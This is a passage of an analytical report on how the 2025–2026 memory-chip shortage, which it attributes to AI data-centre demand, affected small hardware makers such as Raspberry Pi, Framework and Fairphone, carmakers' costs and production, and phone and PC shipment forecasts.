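Some suppliers also want to be paid earlier. In February, the chief executive of Phison, which makes controller chips for flash storage, said that at least one chip manufacturer was demanding three years' payment upfront in cash. Even much milder terms can be hard on a small firm. If the memory in a device goes from $20 to $100, a company that builds 10,000 devices spends $1 million on memory instead of $200,000. If it must also pay six months before it sells anything, it probably has to borrow most of that.

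By September, small makers were having more trouble finding chips than paying for them, according to a Reuters report covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*. Some were ordering months in advance, and some were testing incoming chips to make sure they were genuine.

Companies that turn to unfamiliar traders when their usual distributor runs out are more likely to receive counterfeits. A fake may be a lower-capacity chip relabelled as a larger one, or a used chip sold as new. Writing data to the whole chip and reading it back will expose a false capacity, but a used flash chip can pass that test and still wear out early.

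### Raspberry Pi's price rises

Raspberry Pi's founder, Eben Upton, said in October 2025 that memory cost more than twice as much as in 2024 and that the company had so far absorbed the increase by accepting lower margins, according to heise online's *Raspberry Pi is struggling with memory prices*. The company then raised the prices of some products by $5 to $10, mostly Compute Modules, which are small boards that other companies build into their own equipment.

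In December Raspberry Pi extended the increases to its ordinary boards and introduced a $45 version of its newest board, the Pi 5, with only 1GB of memory. Two months later it raised prices again, saying in *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) that the cost of some memory parts had more than doubled in a quarter. It raised them again on 1 April.

The table uses the February list prices from OMG! Ubuntu (2026). The other prices come from subtracting February's increases and adding April's.

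| Pi 5 memory | December 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | Rise since December | Rise per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1GB | $45 | $45 | $45 | $0 | $0 |
| 2GB | $55 | $65 | $65 | $10 | $5 |
| 4GB | $70 | $85 | $110 | $40 | $10 |
| 8GB | $95 | $125 | $175 | $80 | $10 |
| 16GB | $145 | $205 | $305 | $160 | $10 |

The February and April increases add up to exactly $10 per gigabyte for the three larger sizes. Earlier increases were smaller. The 8GB board originally cost $80 and the 16GB board $120, according to BGR's *Not Even The Raspberry Pi Is Safe From The RAM Crisis* (2026), so by April their prices had risen by a total of $11.88 and $11.56 per gigabyte.

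In April, Raspberry Pi said the LPDDR4 memory on these boards cost seven times as much as a year earlier. If the boards' price rise of about $11.70 per gigabyte covered the whole increase and nothing else, the memory went from about $1.95 to $13.65 per gigabyte. Raspberry Pi says it passes on only "a portion" of the increase, so it was probably paying more than $13.65.

Raspberry Pi also chose to protect some customers more than others. In April, it kept the 2GB Pi 5 at $65 but raised the price of Compute Modules with 2GB by $12.50, or $6.25 per gigabyte. This kept its cheapest boards affordable for schools and hobbyists, while industrial customers paid more for the same amount of memory. Businesses that have designed a product around a Compute Module can't easily switch to something else.

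In April Raspberry Pi also introduced a 3GB version of the older Pi 4, at $83.75, so that people who need more than 2GB don't have to pay for 4GB. It advised customers to buy only as much memory as they need. Choosing the 8GB Pi 5 over the 16GB version saved $40 originally and $130 in April.

Raspberry Pi has not raised the prices of its older products. The Pi Zero and the Pi 3 use LPDDR2, an even older type of memory, and the company had a large stock of it. The Pi 400, a computer built into a keyboard, still cost $60 with 4GB of memory, $50 less than a bare Pi 5 board with the same amount.

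Raspberry Pi seems to have had fewer problems with supply than with price. When a customer asked in April how long the 2GB boards would last, James Hughes, an engineer at the company, replied that there were "no shortages at this stage". The company has said since October 2025 that it will reverse its price increases when memory gets cheaper.

### Framework's published prices

Framework has kept a public log of its memory prices since December 2025, which makes it the best-documented small buyer. In *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (2026), chief executive Nirav Patel promised to explain every price change, raise prices only enough to cover higher costs, and lower them when costs fall.

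The company bases its memory prices on the average cost of its stock. Suppose it has 1,000 modules that cost $100 each and buys 1,000 more at $200. The average is $150. If it then sells half its stock and buys another 1,000 at $200, the average rises to $175, although the supplier's price hasn't changed. This protects customers at first, but the company's prices keep rising for some time after the supplier's price levels off. They will also fall slowly when memory gets cheaper.

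Framework first raised the price of the DDR5 modules it sells with laptops that customers assemble themselves by 50%. It also began requiring customers who returned a laptop to send back the memory, because its modules were so far below the market price that resellers might have bought laptops just to keep the memory. It had already stopped selling memory separately in November, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026).

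| Date | Framework's DDR5 price per GB | 32GB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | $10 | $320 |
| 11 February 2026 | $12–16 | $384–512 |
| 9 March 2026 | $13–18 | $416–576 |

DDR5 prices then changed little for several months, while other parts became much more expensive. The worst case was LPCAMM2, a removable card of low-power memory for the new Laptop 13 Pro. Framework had expected the card's cost to rise by a "low-to-mid double digit percentage" between the second and third quarters, but in July, shortly before the first laptops were due to ship, the supplier more than doubled the price.

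Patel said Framework couldn't absorb this without real financial risk. The company had enough cards for every existing order but too few of the larger ones, so it changed many later orders from 64GB to 32GB, and some from 32GB to 16GB, and charged the original price of the smaller card. Framework had always tried to guarantee that customers got the computer they ordered, but these customers got one with less memory, at a lower price.

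Notebookcheck reported that new customers had to pay $800 for 32GB or $1,600 for 64GB. That is $25 per gigabyte, the same rate for which Patel had criticised Apple seven months earlier. Framework says the new cards cost it more than that.

In September Framework found a limited number of Micron cards at a lower price. It reduced its prices, first for some waiting customers and later for everyone, and refunded the difference to people who had already received their laptops. This is good evidence that Framework keeps its promise to lower prices. Its promise to charge no more than its costs require is harder to check, because it doesn't publish its supplier invoices. But customers can buy a laptop without DDR5 memory and get the modules elsewhere, which limits how much Framework could overcharge.

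### Fairphone and the 60% figure

Fairphone's chief executive, Raymond van Eck, said in September 2026 that memory can make up almost 60% of the materials cost of a phone that sells for around $400. Fairphone's own phones sell for much more, so memory should be a smaller share of their materials cost, though some headlines applied his figure to them. The figure is close to Omdia's first-quarter estimate for phones under $400. Memory prices rose steeply after that quarter, so by September 60% may have been too low for a phone whose specifications hadn't changed.

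While other phone makers were cutting memory, Fairphone added some. In August it launched the Gen. 6+ with 12GB, its most so far, for €649, according to Telecompaper's *Fairphone updates Gen 6 phone with more memory, new processor* (2026). In *Defying RAMageddon with the new Fairphone* (2026), van Eck explained that the company had saved money by reusing the previous model's body and replaceable parts. He also credited long relationships with suppliers, who he said liked being associated with Fairphone's social and environmental goals.

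The savings on design are plausible, since a new body needs new moulds and testing, and a small company has to spread that cost over few phones. The effect of suppliers' goodwill is harder to assess. It may have helped Fairphone get chips, but it didn't keep their prices low for long.

Sixteen weeks after the launch, Fairphone raised its European prices by €100. The 8GB Gen. 6 now costs €699 and the 12GB Gen. 6+ costs €749 (Simons, 2026, *Fairphone Gen 6, Gen 6 Plus get a price hike*). Fairphone attributed the increase entirely to memory and flash (Brecher, *Fairphone 6+ wird wegen DRAM-Krise deutlich teurer*). But the American price for the same phone stayed at $649.99, so Fairphone also took local conditions into account. It had only just started selling phones in the US and may not have wanted to raise the price so soon.

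Fairphone's 12GB phone still costs only €50 more than the 8GB one and has a newer processor. At the September contract price of ordinary DDR5, 4GB of chips alone cost $96. Phones use a different type of memory, but the small price difference suggests that Fairphone either bought its memory earlier or earns less on the better model. Jolla, a Finnish company that sells a Linux phone for €649, also charged €50 to go from 8GB to 12GB. It took €99 deposits for a run of 1,000 phones, so it had a good idea of how much memory it would need before building them.

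Commodore, a revived computer brand, chose used memory instead. In June it cut the price of its Callback 8020 flip phone from $499 to $399 by fitting recycled chips as standard and no longer including earphones, according to *Commodore drops Callback flip phone by $100* (James, 2026). Commodore tells customers that the chips are used, and they can pay extra for new ones. Removing the earphones accounts for some of the $100 cut, so it isn't clear how much the recycled memory saves.

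### Micron closes Crucial

People who build their own PCs buy memory as a separate part, so they have no manufacturer to absorb some of the price increase. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory and storage to consumers under the Crucial name, one of the best-known brands, with the last shipments to shops in February 2026. It said it wanted to improve supply for its larger strategic customers in faster-growing markets, and pointed to demand from AI data centres.

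Selling to consumers means packaging modules individually, supplying many shops and handling returns. That was worthwhile when memory was plentiful and Micron needed buyers. Once cloud companies were willing to buy everything it could make, Micron could earn as much or more from the same chips with far less work.

Some of Micron's chips still reached home PCs after Crucial closed. Companies such as ADATA buy chips from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix and assemble them into modules, and Framework was still buying finished cards from Micron in September. But Crucial got its chips from its parent company, while the remaining module brands have to buy theirs, mostly from suppliers that put servers first.

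### What a DDR5 kit costs

By February 2026, a standard 32GB DDR5 kit cost more than four times its earlier price, according to Overclock3D's *Raspberry Pi confirms up to $60 price increases due to memory costs* (2026). In Singapore, some memory prices had risen by up to 500% by March. Fok (2026) found in *Global AI boom takes its toll on Singapore's chip sector* that customers there were putting off upgrades, repair shops were losing business and traders were keeping as little stock as possible.

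AFP visited computer shops in Hong Kong and found that the price of 16GB of memory had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500 by August (*AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). One shop had pinned news articles about the shortage next to its price list to explain the increase to confused customers.

In US dollars, the Hong Kong price rose from about $38–51 to $192, or from roughly $2.40–3.20 to $12 per gigabyte. At the old rate, 32GB would have cost about $77–103. Four times that is $308–412, which overlaps with the $384–512 that 32GB would cost at Framework's February rates. The sources cover different shops and products, but the increases they report are reasonably similar in size.

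Retail prices then rose more slowly than contract prices. Framework charged the same price for its 32GB module from March until November, while the contract price of DDR5 chips kept rising, reaching $24 per gigabyte by September. That is twice the August price in Hong Kong and well above the top of Framework's March range, even though the price of a finished module also covers a circuit board, assembly and the seller's margin.

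Framework had kept its prices down by selling older, cheaper stock. In November it said some of that stock had run out, and it raised the prices of its 16GB, 32GB and 48GB modules. Its new 16GB and 32GB prices were within the range at other shops. A 32GB module therefore cost more than $416 at the end of 2026, at least four times what the old Hong Kong rate implies. Other sellers may have to raise their prices as their stock runs out.

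In late 2025, Japanese electronics stores began limiting how many hard disks each customer could buy, according to TechCentral's *Smartphone prices set to jump as memory crunch hits consumer tech* (2025).

IDC (2025) predicted that small local PC makers and people who build their own machines would suffer most, and that large manufacturers could win gamers over with ready-built PCs. If the parts for a home-built PC cost $1,000, including $100 for memory, and the price of the memory rises to $450, the total rises by 35%. HP's build cost rose by about as much, but HP can negotiate with suppliers and spread the increase across its products. The home builder's main advantage is being able to reuse old memory modules, provided the new motherboard accepts them.

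### Closures and cancelled products

In June, Framework paused production of its 250GB Storage Expansion Card, a small removable drive, because new ones would have cost many times as much to make. It kept selling the remaining stock and hoped to restart production with flash from another supplier. This is the clearest case of a small maker halting a product because of memory, since Framework itself gave the reason, but the card is only an accessory and the company didn't cancel it.

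The evidence for closures is much weaker. Phison's chief executive warned in February that the flash shortage could put entire consumer electronics companies out of business during 2026, but Phison sells storage parts, and its chief executive named no company that had closed. Framework was more specific, saying in July that absorbing the new LPCAMM2 price would put it at real financial risk, but it avoided that risk by passing on much of the cost.

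Raspberry Pi, Fairphone and Framework are also better placed than many small firms because they have loyal customers and can explain a price increase to them directly. A company that makes an unbranded tablet or a baby monitor for a supermarket has neither advantage, and if it cancels a product before announcing it, outsiders are unlikely to hear why.

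## Cars: a small cost that can stop a production line

Even after a year of price increases, memory costs well under 1% of the selling price of most cars, while it makes up about half the build cost of a cheap phone. Carmakers can therefore afford to pay several times the old price. Failing to get enough chips is the bigger danger, because they can't sell a car without its dashboard computer.

### Where a car uses memory

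Most of a car's DRAM is in the cockpit and the driver-assistance system, according to Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S (2025), who study the car industry for S&P Global. The cockpit computer runs the touchscreen, the digital instruments and the navigation. The driver-assistance computer continuously processes data from cameras and other sensors so that the car can brake for a pedestrian or stay in its lane. Cars also need memory for telematics, the mobile connection they use to send data and receive software updates.

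| Car | Period | Memory per car | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest size class, average | 2025 | About $24 | Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S |
| Premium, with advanced cockpit and driver assistance | 2025 | Over $150 | Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S |
| Mid-range to high-end | Before the price rise | $40–90 | Gasgoo |
| Mid-range to high-end | June 2026 | $90–220 | Gasgoo |
| Some high-end "intelligent" models | June 2026 | Over $500 | Gasgoo |

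The last three rows come from Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year*, which cites TrendForce and other industry reports. Those three rows may include flash storage, while the first two cover only DRAM.

At the contract price of ordinary DDR5 in October 2025, $24 would have bought about 5.5GB and $150 about 34GB. These amounts are only a rough guide, because memory approved for cars is priced separately, but they suggest that a small car has about as much memory as a cheap phone and a premium car about as much as a powerful laptop.

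Gasgoo also puts the car industry's share of the DRAM market at about 3%. If that was its share of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, carmakers and their suppliers bought about $1.2 billion of DRAM that quarter. The industry builds roughly 90 million cars and light trucks a year, so at that rate the average vehicle would contain about $55 of DRAM, between the two S&P figures.

New cars in the US now sell for more than $50,000 on average, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *AI数据中心挤占产能，全球车企再临缺芯风险* (2026). Memory that costs $220 is 0.4% of that price, and $500 is 1%.

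Carmakers have still paid more than analysts expected. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S forecast that DRAM prices in new automotive contracts would rise by 70–100% in 2026. Based on Gasgoo's ranges, the memory cost per car had already risen by about 125–145% by June.

### Why a missing chip costs more than an expensive one

General Motors (2026) reported an operating margin of 8.6% in North America for the second quarter, or $4,300 on $50,000 of revenue. If the memory in a car went from $55 to $220, the extra $165 would use up about 4% of that profit. For the $700 laptop discussed earlier, the increase in memory and storage costs was more than three times the maker's operating profit. But if GM couldn't get the memory and didn't build the car, it would lose the whole $4,300 and still have to pay for the factory.

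A carmaker should therefore be willing to pay a very high price for the last few chips it needs. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S predicted that suppliers would provide the volume carmakers needed in 2026 and 2027 if carmakers matched what other industries paid. But carmakers are bidding against much richer customers. Guancha reported that data-centre operators will pay up to ten times the normal price for hardware.

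Carmakers also have less control over their supply than phone brands do. They usually buy a finished dashboard or driver-assistance computer from a parts supplier, which buys the memory. If that supplier runs out of memory chips, the carmaker can't simply leave the computer out, because regulations require many driver-assistance features, especially in Europe, as S&P Global (2026) pointed out in May.

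Stockpiling helps for a while, but cars use many types of DRAM that aren't interchangeable, so a large stock of one type doesn't help when another runs out. Christian Grimmelt of the consulting firm AlixPartners said in Guancha that few companies hold much more stock because high interest rates make it expensive to keep. Texas Instruments' chief executive, Haviv Ilan, said in the summer that car customers had cut their chip inventories to very low levels.

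### Older memory with an end date

Many cars use DDR4 and LPDDR4, which suppliers are retiring. Suppliers have said they will keep making both for cars after they stop making them for consumer products, and S&P estimates this will last until the end of 2027. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expect supply to dry up quickly after that, "no matter how much automakers are willing to pay".

As of a December 2025 forecast, all ten of the most common cockpit designs planned for 2028 used the older memory, as did eight of the ten most common driver-assistance designs. Engineers choose a car model's electronics long before it goes on sale, and the model then stays in production for years.

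As with cheap phones, switching to newer memory often means changing the processor and the circuit board. For a car, the parts supplier also has to adapt the software and repeat the required safety and durability tests. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S thought two years was enough time to switch to LPDDR5 if everyone involved acted quickly, but one of those years has passed.

Carmakers that moved early to processors that use LPDDR5 are less exposed, even if their cars contain more memory. They still compete with data centres for LPDDR5, but suppliers are investing in it. S&P also expects some relief from CXMT, which is starting to make DRAM approved for cars, although its output will go to Chinese customers first.

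### How this differs from the shortage of 2020–23

The earlier chip shortage cut production by more than 10 million cars in 2021 alone, according to Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S. It mainly involved microcontrollers and analog chips, cheap parts that control or measure things throughout a car, so it affected nearly every model. Hoarding, competition from makers of home electronics, and carmakers' own erratic orders made it worse.

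S&P Global (2026) told car dealers in February that the memory shortage would mainly affect vehicles with advanced digital features. It said the problem was more about cost and allocation than stopped production lines, "at least initially".

During the earlier shortage, carmakers could recover their higher costs because government stimulus supported demand in the US and new-car prices reached records. Guancha reports that inflation and high interest rates have since made American buyers more cautious, so carmakers have to absorb more of the cost increase themselves.

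### What carmakers reported

| Company | What happened in 2026 | Amount | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Higher commodity costs | About $2 billion | DRAM, logistics, metals |
| GM | Facility to pay suppliers in advance | $4.5 billion | Securing critical parts, including chips |
| Ford, Honda and others | Spending to keep parts coming | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Supply of parts |
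| Toyota | Higher production costs | Not given | Chip prices |
| Subaru | US factory stopped | Three days | Shortage of some semiconductors |
| BYD | Higher price for driver assistance | 20% | Memory shortage |

GM's $2 billion is the largest cost in the table, but the company hasn't said how much of it is memory. EconoTimes' *GM Expects $2 Billion in Commodity Inflation* (2026) reports that the total includes DRAM and logistics. Even if all of it were memory, it would be about 1% of GM's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

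The July headline of Morales (2026), *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*, described GM as warning of "vast cost increases". GM's costs for the year were at the top of its forecast range, but its adjusted operating profit still rose 22% in the third quarter, to $4.1 billion, according to KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*. Finance chief Paul Jacobson named steel, aluminium and logistics as the costs that had risen most sharply in recent months.

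GM and Ford have both agreed to buy memory directly from Micron instead of relying entirely on parts suppliers as they used to, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting (Quintet, 2026, *AI Memory Chip Shortage Could Drive Up Car Prices in 2027*). GM has also drawn on its $4.5 billion facility to buy semiconductors, people familiar with the matter said.

Smaller carmakers have less to offer memory suppliers. RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the American electric-car maker Rivian, said in November that the company was spending an "enormous amount of time" on memory, Levin reports in *The AI Boom Is Making Ordinary Car Parts Harder To Get*. Rivian also had trouble with circuit boards. S&P considers Tesla and China's electric-car start-ups the most exposed to memory prices and shortages, because their cars come with advanced screens and automated driving as standard.

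### Lost production

Subaru's stoppage is the clearest case of lost production. The company halted its only US factory, in Lafayette, Indiana, for three days in October and November. If the factory normally runs 240 days a year, that is a little over 1% of its annual output.

Memory may not have been the missing part. Quintet and Guancha both attribute Subaru's stoppage to semiconductors in general, and other car chips were also scarce. In November, Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips such as diodes and transistors, was "totally oversubscribed", according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive blamed competitors for shifting capacity away from such parts, and said data centres and robotics were also using up capacity. AI demand could therefore have contributed to Subaru's stoppage without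 any shortage of memory.

The evidence is weaker still for Ford, which stopped making F-150 pickups at a Detroit-area plant for nearly a week in September. Claims Journal's *Ford F-150 Truck Production Down Nearly A Week at Michigan Plant* (2026) attributes this to a supply issue, which could involve any of a truck's thousands of parts.

Analysts disagreed about how much production carmakers would lose. In January, the bank UBS warned that the DRAM shortage could become disruptive from the second quarter, according to IBS Electronics' *DRAM Shortage Risk Emerges for Automakers as AI Pulls Supply* (2026). In their S&P forecast, Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expected no effect on total car production, only isolated disruption caused mostly by panic buying. Guancha reported no industry-wide stoppages as of December, so the S&P forecast has been closer so far.

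### Have carmakers raised prices or removed features?

In early August, an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat described cars as "potentially next" for price increases. The Chinese electric-car maker BYD had already raised the price of driver assistance by 20% in July. This is the best evidence that a carmaker passed on memory costs, but it concerns only one feature. On a $1,000 option, the increase would be $200. Gasgoo's ranges imply that memory had added less than that, $50–130, to the cost of a mid-range or high-end car.

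Other Chinese carmakers were reconsidering their prices, according to DIGITIMES's *AI-driven DRAM surge hits EV costs, forcing Chinese automakers to rethink pricing* (2026). A week earlier, *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains* (Huang, 2026) had described carmakers absorbing higher costs. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, called the company's pricing "consistent" that month.

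American industry groups had warned of much larger effects. In June, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, signed a letter to the US government with groups representing retailers and makers of electronics and medical devices. They said the memory shortage could raise consumer prices sharply, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews. They were asking for help, so they had a reason to stress the danger.

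There is less evidence that carmakers removed features. S&P told dealers in February to expect changes to option packages and limited availability of some displays and driver-assistance systems. By May it was stressing that such cuts are hard, because the features that use the most memory are often the ones that attract buyers. GM, by contrast, plans to make Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, standard on expensive versions of its next large pickups and optional on most other versions. It expects this to put the system in 160,000 more vehicles.

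According to Guancha, some carmakers are redesigning systems to avoid the scarcest chips or replacing several small computers with a central one that needs fewer chips. These changes can save memory without the buyer losing any features.

S&P thinks a worse shortage would lead carmakers to build fewer cheap cars instead of removing features from expensive ones. That depends on how much profit each car earns for the memory it uses. By S&P's 2025 figures, the DRAM in a premium car is worth at least six times as much as the DRAM in a very small one, so if memory were the only limit, favouring premium cars would pay only if each earned more than six times as much profit as a very small car. GM sold more large pickups and fewer electric cars in the third quarter, but it had been cutting back on electric cars because the US government withdrew its support for them.

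The most widely quoted figure for car prices is a forecast from Mobility Global, a car-research firm, which expects competition for chips to add about $300 to the cost of the average new vehicle in 2027. For a company that builds 2 million cars a year, that would be $600 million.

Memory would probably not account for all of the $300. If the average car had $55 of DRAM in 2025 and the price of that DRAM rose 3.8-fold, as the market average did in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the increase would be about $154. Further memory price rises in 2027 or higher prices for other chips could account for the rest. Mobility Global said negotiations for 2027 were pushing costs above what it had expected only weeks before.

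The $300 is a cost to carmakers, and buyers may not see it in the list price. Quintet points out that a carmaker can also recover it by reducing incentives. If it cuts a $2,000 discount to $1,700, the buyer pays $300 more even though the sticker price is the same.

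## What shipments, average prices and forecasts show

Worldwide shipments of phones and PCs each fell by about a fifth in the third quarter of 2026, three quarters after memory prices began to climb steeply. Shipments, mainly of PCs, had held up surprisingly well until then because shops, distributors and their customers were buying ahead of price increases.

### Shipments in 2026

Makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22.0% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was the steepest year-on-year fall of any quarter so far. In *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*, Singh (2026) reports that Counterpoint put the fall at 20%, to the lowest level in 14 years.

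Phone shipments fell much less in the first half of 2026 than IDC expected them to fall in the second. TechInsights measured a 5.5% fall in the first quarter. In August, IDC forecast a fall of 16.7% for the full year and 27.2% for the second half, which implies a first-half fall of between 5% and 6% if the fourth quarter of 2025 was about as large as the third.

IDC's PC figures show the same turn more clearly.

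| Quarter | PCs in 2025 | PCs in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.9m | 67.9m | +3.0% |
| Second | 71.7m | 69.0m | −3.8% |
| Third | 78.5m | 62.7m | −20.1% |
| Fourth | 80.5m | about 55m (implied by forecast) | about −31% |

IDC's commentary on the first quarter gives 65.6 million PCs, excluding workstations (powerful computers for professionals), which the later totals include. IDC also revised its second-quarter figure from a first estimate of 68.2 million, which was down 4.9% and would be the first fall after nine quarters of growth, according to Gibson (2026), in *PC shipments tank as memory crunch bites*. Omdia counted 65.7 million PCs that quarter, down 3.6%, according to DoNews' *2026年Q2全球PC出货量同比下降3.6%*.

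The last row comes from IDC's December forecast of 255 million PCs for the year. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves about 55 million, so IDC seems to expect a far worse fourth quarter than it did in the spring, when it warned of a fall of up to 20%. The drop looks larger because it is measured against late 2025, when early orders had raised shipments.

### How early ordering delayed the fall

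Suppose shops normally sell 100 PCs a quarter and order 100 to replace them. Higher prices then cut their sales to 90 a quarter. If the shops still order 100 in the first quarter, because they expect prices to rise further, they have 10 PCs left over and need only 80 new ones in the second. Shipments are unchanged in the first quarter and 20% below normal in the second, although customers buy 10% fewer PCs than normal in both.

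IDC noted in December 2025 that sellers of phones and PCs were already building up stock. In the first quarter of 2026, consumers and companies also bought PCs early, and IDC attributed most of that quarter's growth to these purchases. By the third quarter, sellers were working through the PCs they had taken in the second, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). PC shipments normally rise from the second quarter to the third, but in 2026 they fell 9.1%.

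PC shipments fell by 7.6% over the first three quarters combined. That figure is probably a better guide to what customers bought than the 3% rise in the first quarter or the 20% fall in the third, though it still includes some machines that shops hadn't sold.

Early ordering explains less of the fall in phone shipments, which were already shrinking at the start of the year. During the Double 11 shopping festival, early in the fourth quarter, people in China bought 22% fewer smartphones than a year before, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Shops running down their stock can't explain that drop, because it measures what users bought, though China may not be typical.

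### How IDC's phone forecast changed

IDC's forecast for 2026 phone shipments got worse until August and then improved slightly, while its forecast for 2027 kept getting worse.

| Forecast made | Phones in 2026 | Phones in 2027 | Phones in 2028 | Average phone price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | | | |
| December 2025, two scenarios | −2.9% or −5.2% | | | Up 3–5% or 6–8% |
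| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | +5.2% | $523 |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | +5.5% | $550 |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% (calculated) | | $581 |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% | $586 |

The November figure comes from Hetzscholdt's *Demand destruction is now measurable* (2026). In December 2025, IDC kept its official forecast but published two scenarios for what might happen if the shortage got worse.

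By February the outlook was worse than the more pessimistic scenario. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) cited rising memory prices and smaller makers that struggled to find or pay for memory. In May, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) added the effects of the US-Iran war on oil prices and transport. The August cut was the largest after February's. By then memory cost over 300% more than a year earlier, and makers were passing on more of the increase than IDC had expected, so IDC also raised its forecast for the average price.

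In December, IDC expected nearly 40 million fewer phones across 2026 and 2027 than it had in August. It raised its 2026 forecast by about 35 million. But it cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

Makers may have built phones in 2026 that they would otherwise have built in 2027. IDC reported in October that some brands raised their production plans because they feared parts would be harder to get. But Counterpoint reported in November that several contract manufacturers, which assemble phones for other companies, had reduced capacity after large Android brands cut their orders, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Brands may have responded differently, so it is hard to say how much production moved from 2027 to 2026.

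The improvement also depends on the fourth quarter. Under the same assumption about 2025 as before, and given the third-quarter results, phone shipments would have had to fall by about a third in the fourth quarter to match IDC's August forecast. To match the December forecast, they would have to fall by about 22%, the same as in the third quarter.

Press summaries of the December forecast give different totals for 2026. Gangwar reports 1.0 billion phones and TechSpot reports 1.09 billion. Of the two, only TechSpot's figure gives 953 million after a 12.6% fall.

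### What IDC and Counterpoint expect in 2027 and 2028

IDC expects makers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, the first total below a billion since 2012, and 227 million PCs, the fewest since 2005. In the spring it had forecast 263 million PCs for 2027, about the same as it then expected for 2026. Even that higher forecast put PC shipments at 294 million in 2030, slightly below the 297 million of 2025.

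Counterpoint agrees with IDC about 2026 but is less pessimistic about the years after. IT之家's *Counterpoint预测2026年全球智能手机出货量下降14.3%，三星、华为逆势增长* (2026) reports Counterpoint's August forecast. The last column of the table compounds the three yearly changes.

| Phone forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, August | −14.3% | −1.4% | +4.8% | about −11% |
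| Counterpoint, November | −13.9% | −6% | +6% | about −14% |
| IDC, December | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% | about −23% |

Counterpoint had expected 2026 to be the low point. Its principal analyst, Yang Wang, told IT之家 that memory supply was tighter than expected because suppliers were still shifting memory from phones to AI and servers. Higher costs were also taking longer to affect model ranges and shops.

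The two firms' forecasts for 2027 differ by about 70 million phones. That is no larger than the change IDC made to its own 2027 forecast between August and December, so the gap doesn't mean one firm has made a mistake. As GeekRadar points out, they agree more about the pressure on cheap phones than about the size of the downturn. Their forecasts for 2028 deserve even less confidence, since IDC still expected in February that phone shipments would grow in 2027.

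### Why the average selling price overstates price rises

In its December forecast, IDC put the average phone price 28.7% higher in 2026 than in 2025. It expects a further increase of 16.5% the year after, which would bring the average to $682. Many buyers will see smaller increases on any particular phone, because the average also rises when cheap models disappear.

If makers sell 50 phones at $150 and 50 at $600, the average price is $375. If they then sell only 20 of the cheap phones and 40 of the expensive ones at the same prices, the average rises 20% to $450, although no phone costs more than before. If every price also goes up by 10%, the average becomes $495, which is 32% higher than it was at first.

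IDC's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average in 2025, when the overall average was about $455, all other phones must have averaged about $691. The middle column of the table keeps the $130 and $691 averages and changes only the number of phones.

| | 2025 | 2027 at 2025 prices | 2027, IDC's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones under $200 | 533m | 180m | 180m |
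| Other phones | 734m | 773m | 773m |
| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |

If the cheap phones cost $130 on average, losing them would by itself raise the average phone price by about 29% over two years. IDC forecasts a rise of 50%, so everything else would account for a further increase of about 17%. If the cheap phones cost between $100 and $150 on average, that further increase is between 14% and 18%.

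This split is approximate. The calculation treats phones whose price rises above $200 as cheap phones that disappeared, so it hides some real price increases. It also counts some changes that aren't price increases. For example, Apple's folding phone, which IDC expects to sell for an average of more than $2,550, raises the average price even if every other phone stays the same price.

Gangwar also reports that IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30% in 2027. Several headlines cited the upper end of that range, which is well above the 16.5% price increase that IDC forecasts for the average phone.

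The figures for the fourth quarter of 2026 are higher still. IDC puts average prices up 42.1% on a year earlier for phones, 34.8% for PCs and 60.5% for Windows laptops in North America, according to Brecher in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*. Brecher writes as if these increases had already happened, but the article appeared on 3 December, before the quarter ended, so they must be partly forecasts.

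For PCs, the average can also understate price rises. Omdia found that mainstream PC lines cost 20–40% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to DoNews. In the spring, IDC forecast that the average PC would cost 18.3% more over the whole year. The IDC figure is lower partly because many PCs sold in the first quarter were still at older prices. But makers were also selling versions with less memory, which lowers the average price without giving buyers a better deal.

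### How official price indices differ

Consumer price indices account for these changes better. National statistical offices follow the same product from month to month, and when a shop replaces it with a new model, they try to adjust for the difference in quality.

If a maker discontinues a $150 phone and nothing else changes, IDC's average price rises, while a consumer price index should stay about the same. If a maker raises a phone's price and also cuts its RAM, IDC's average reflects only the higher price. A consumer price index should rise more, because the buyer also gets less memory.

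Before the shortage, official price indices for phones and computers tended to fall even when shop prices were stable, because statisticians counted a faster processor or a better camera at the same price as a price cut. An official index that stops falling can therefore reflect a real change in what makers charge. It doesn't disprove IDC's 28.7% figure, which measures something different.

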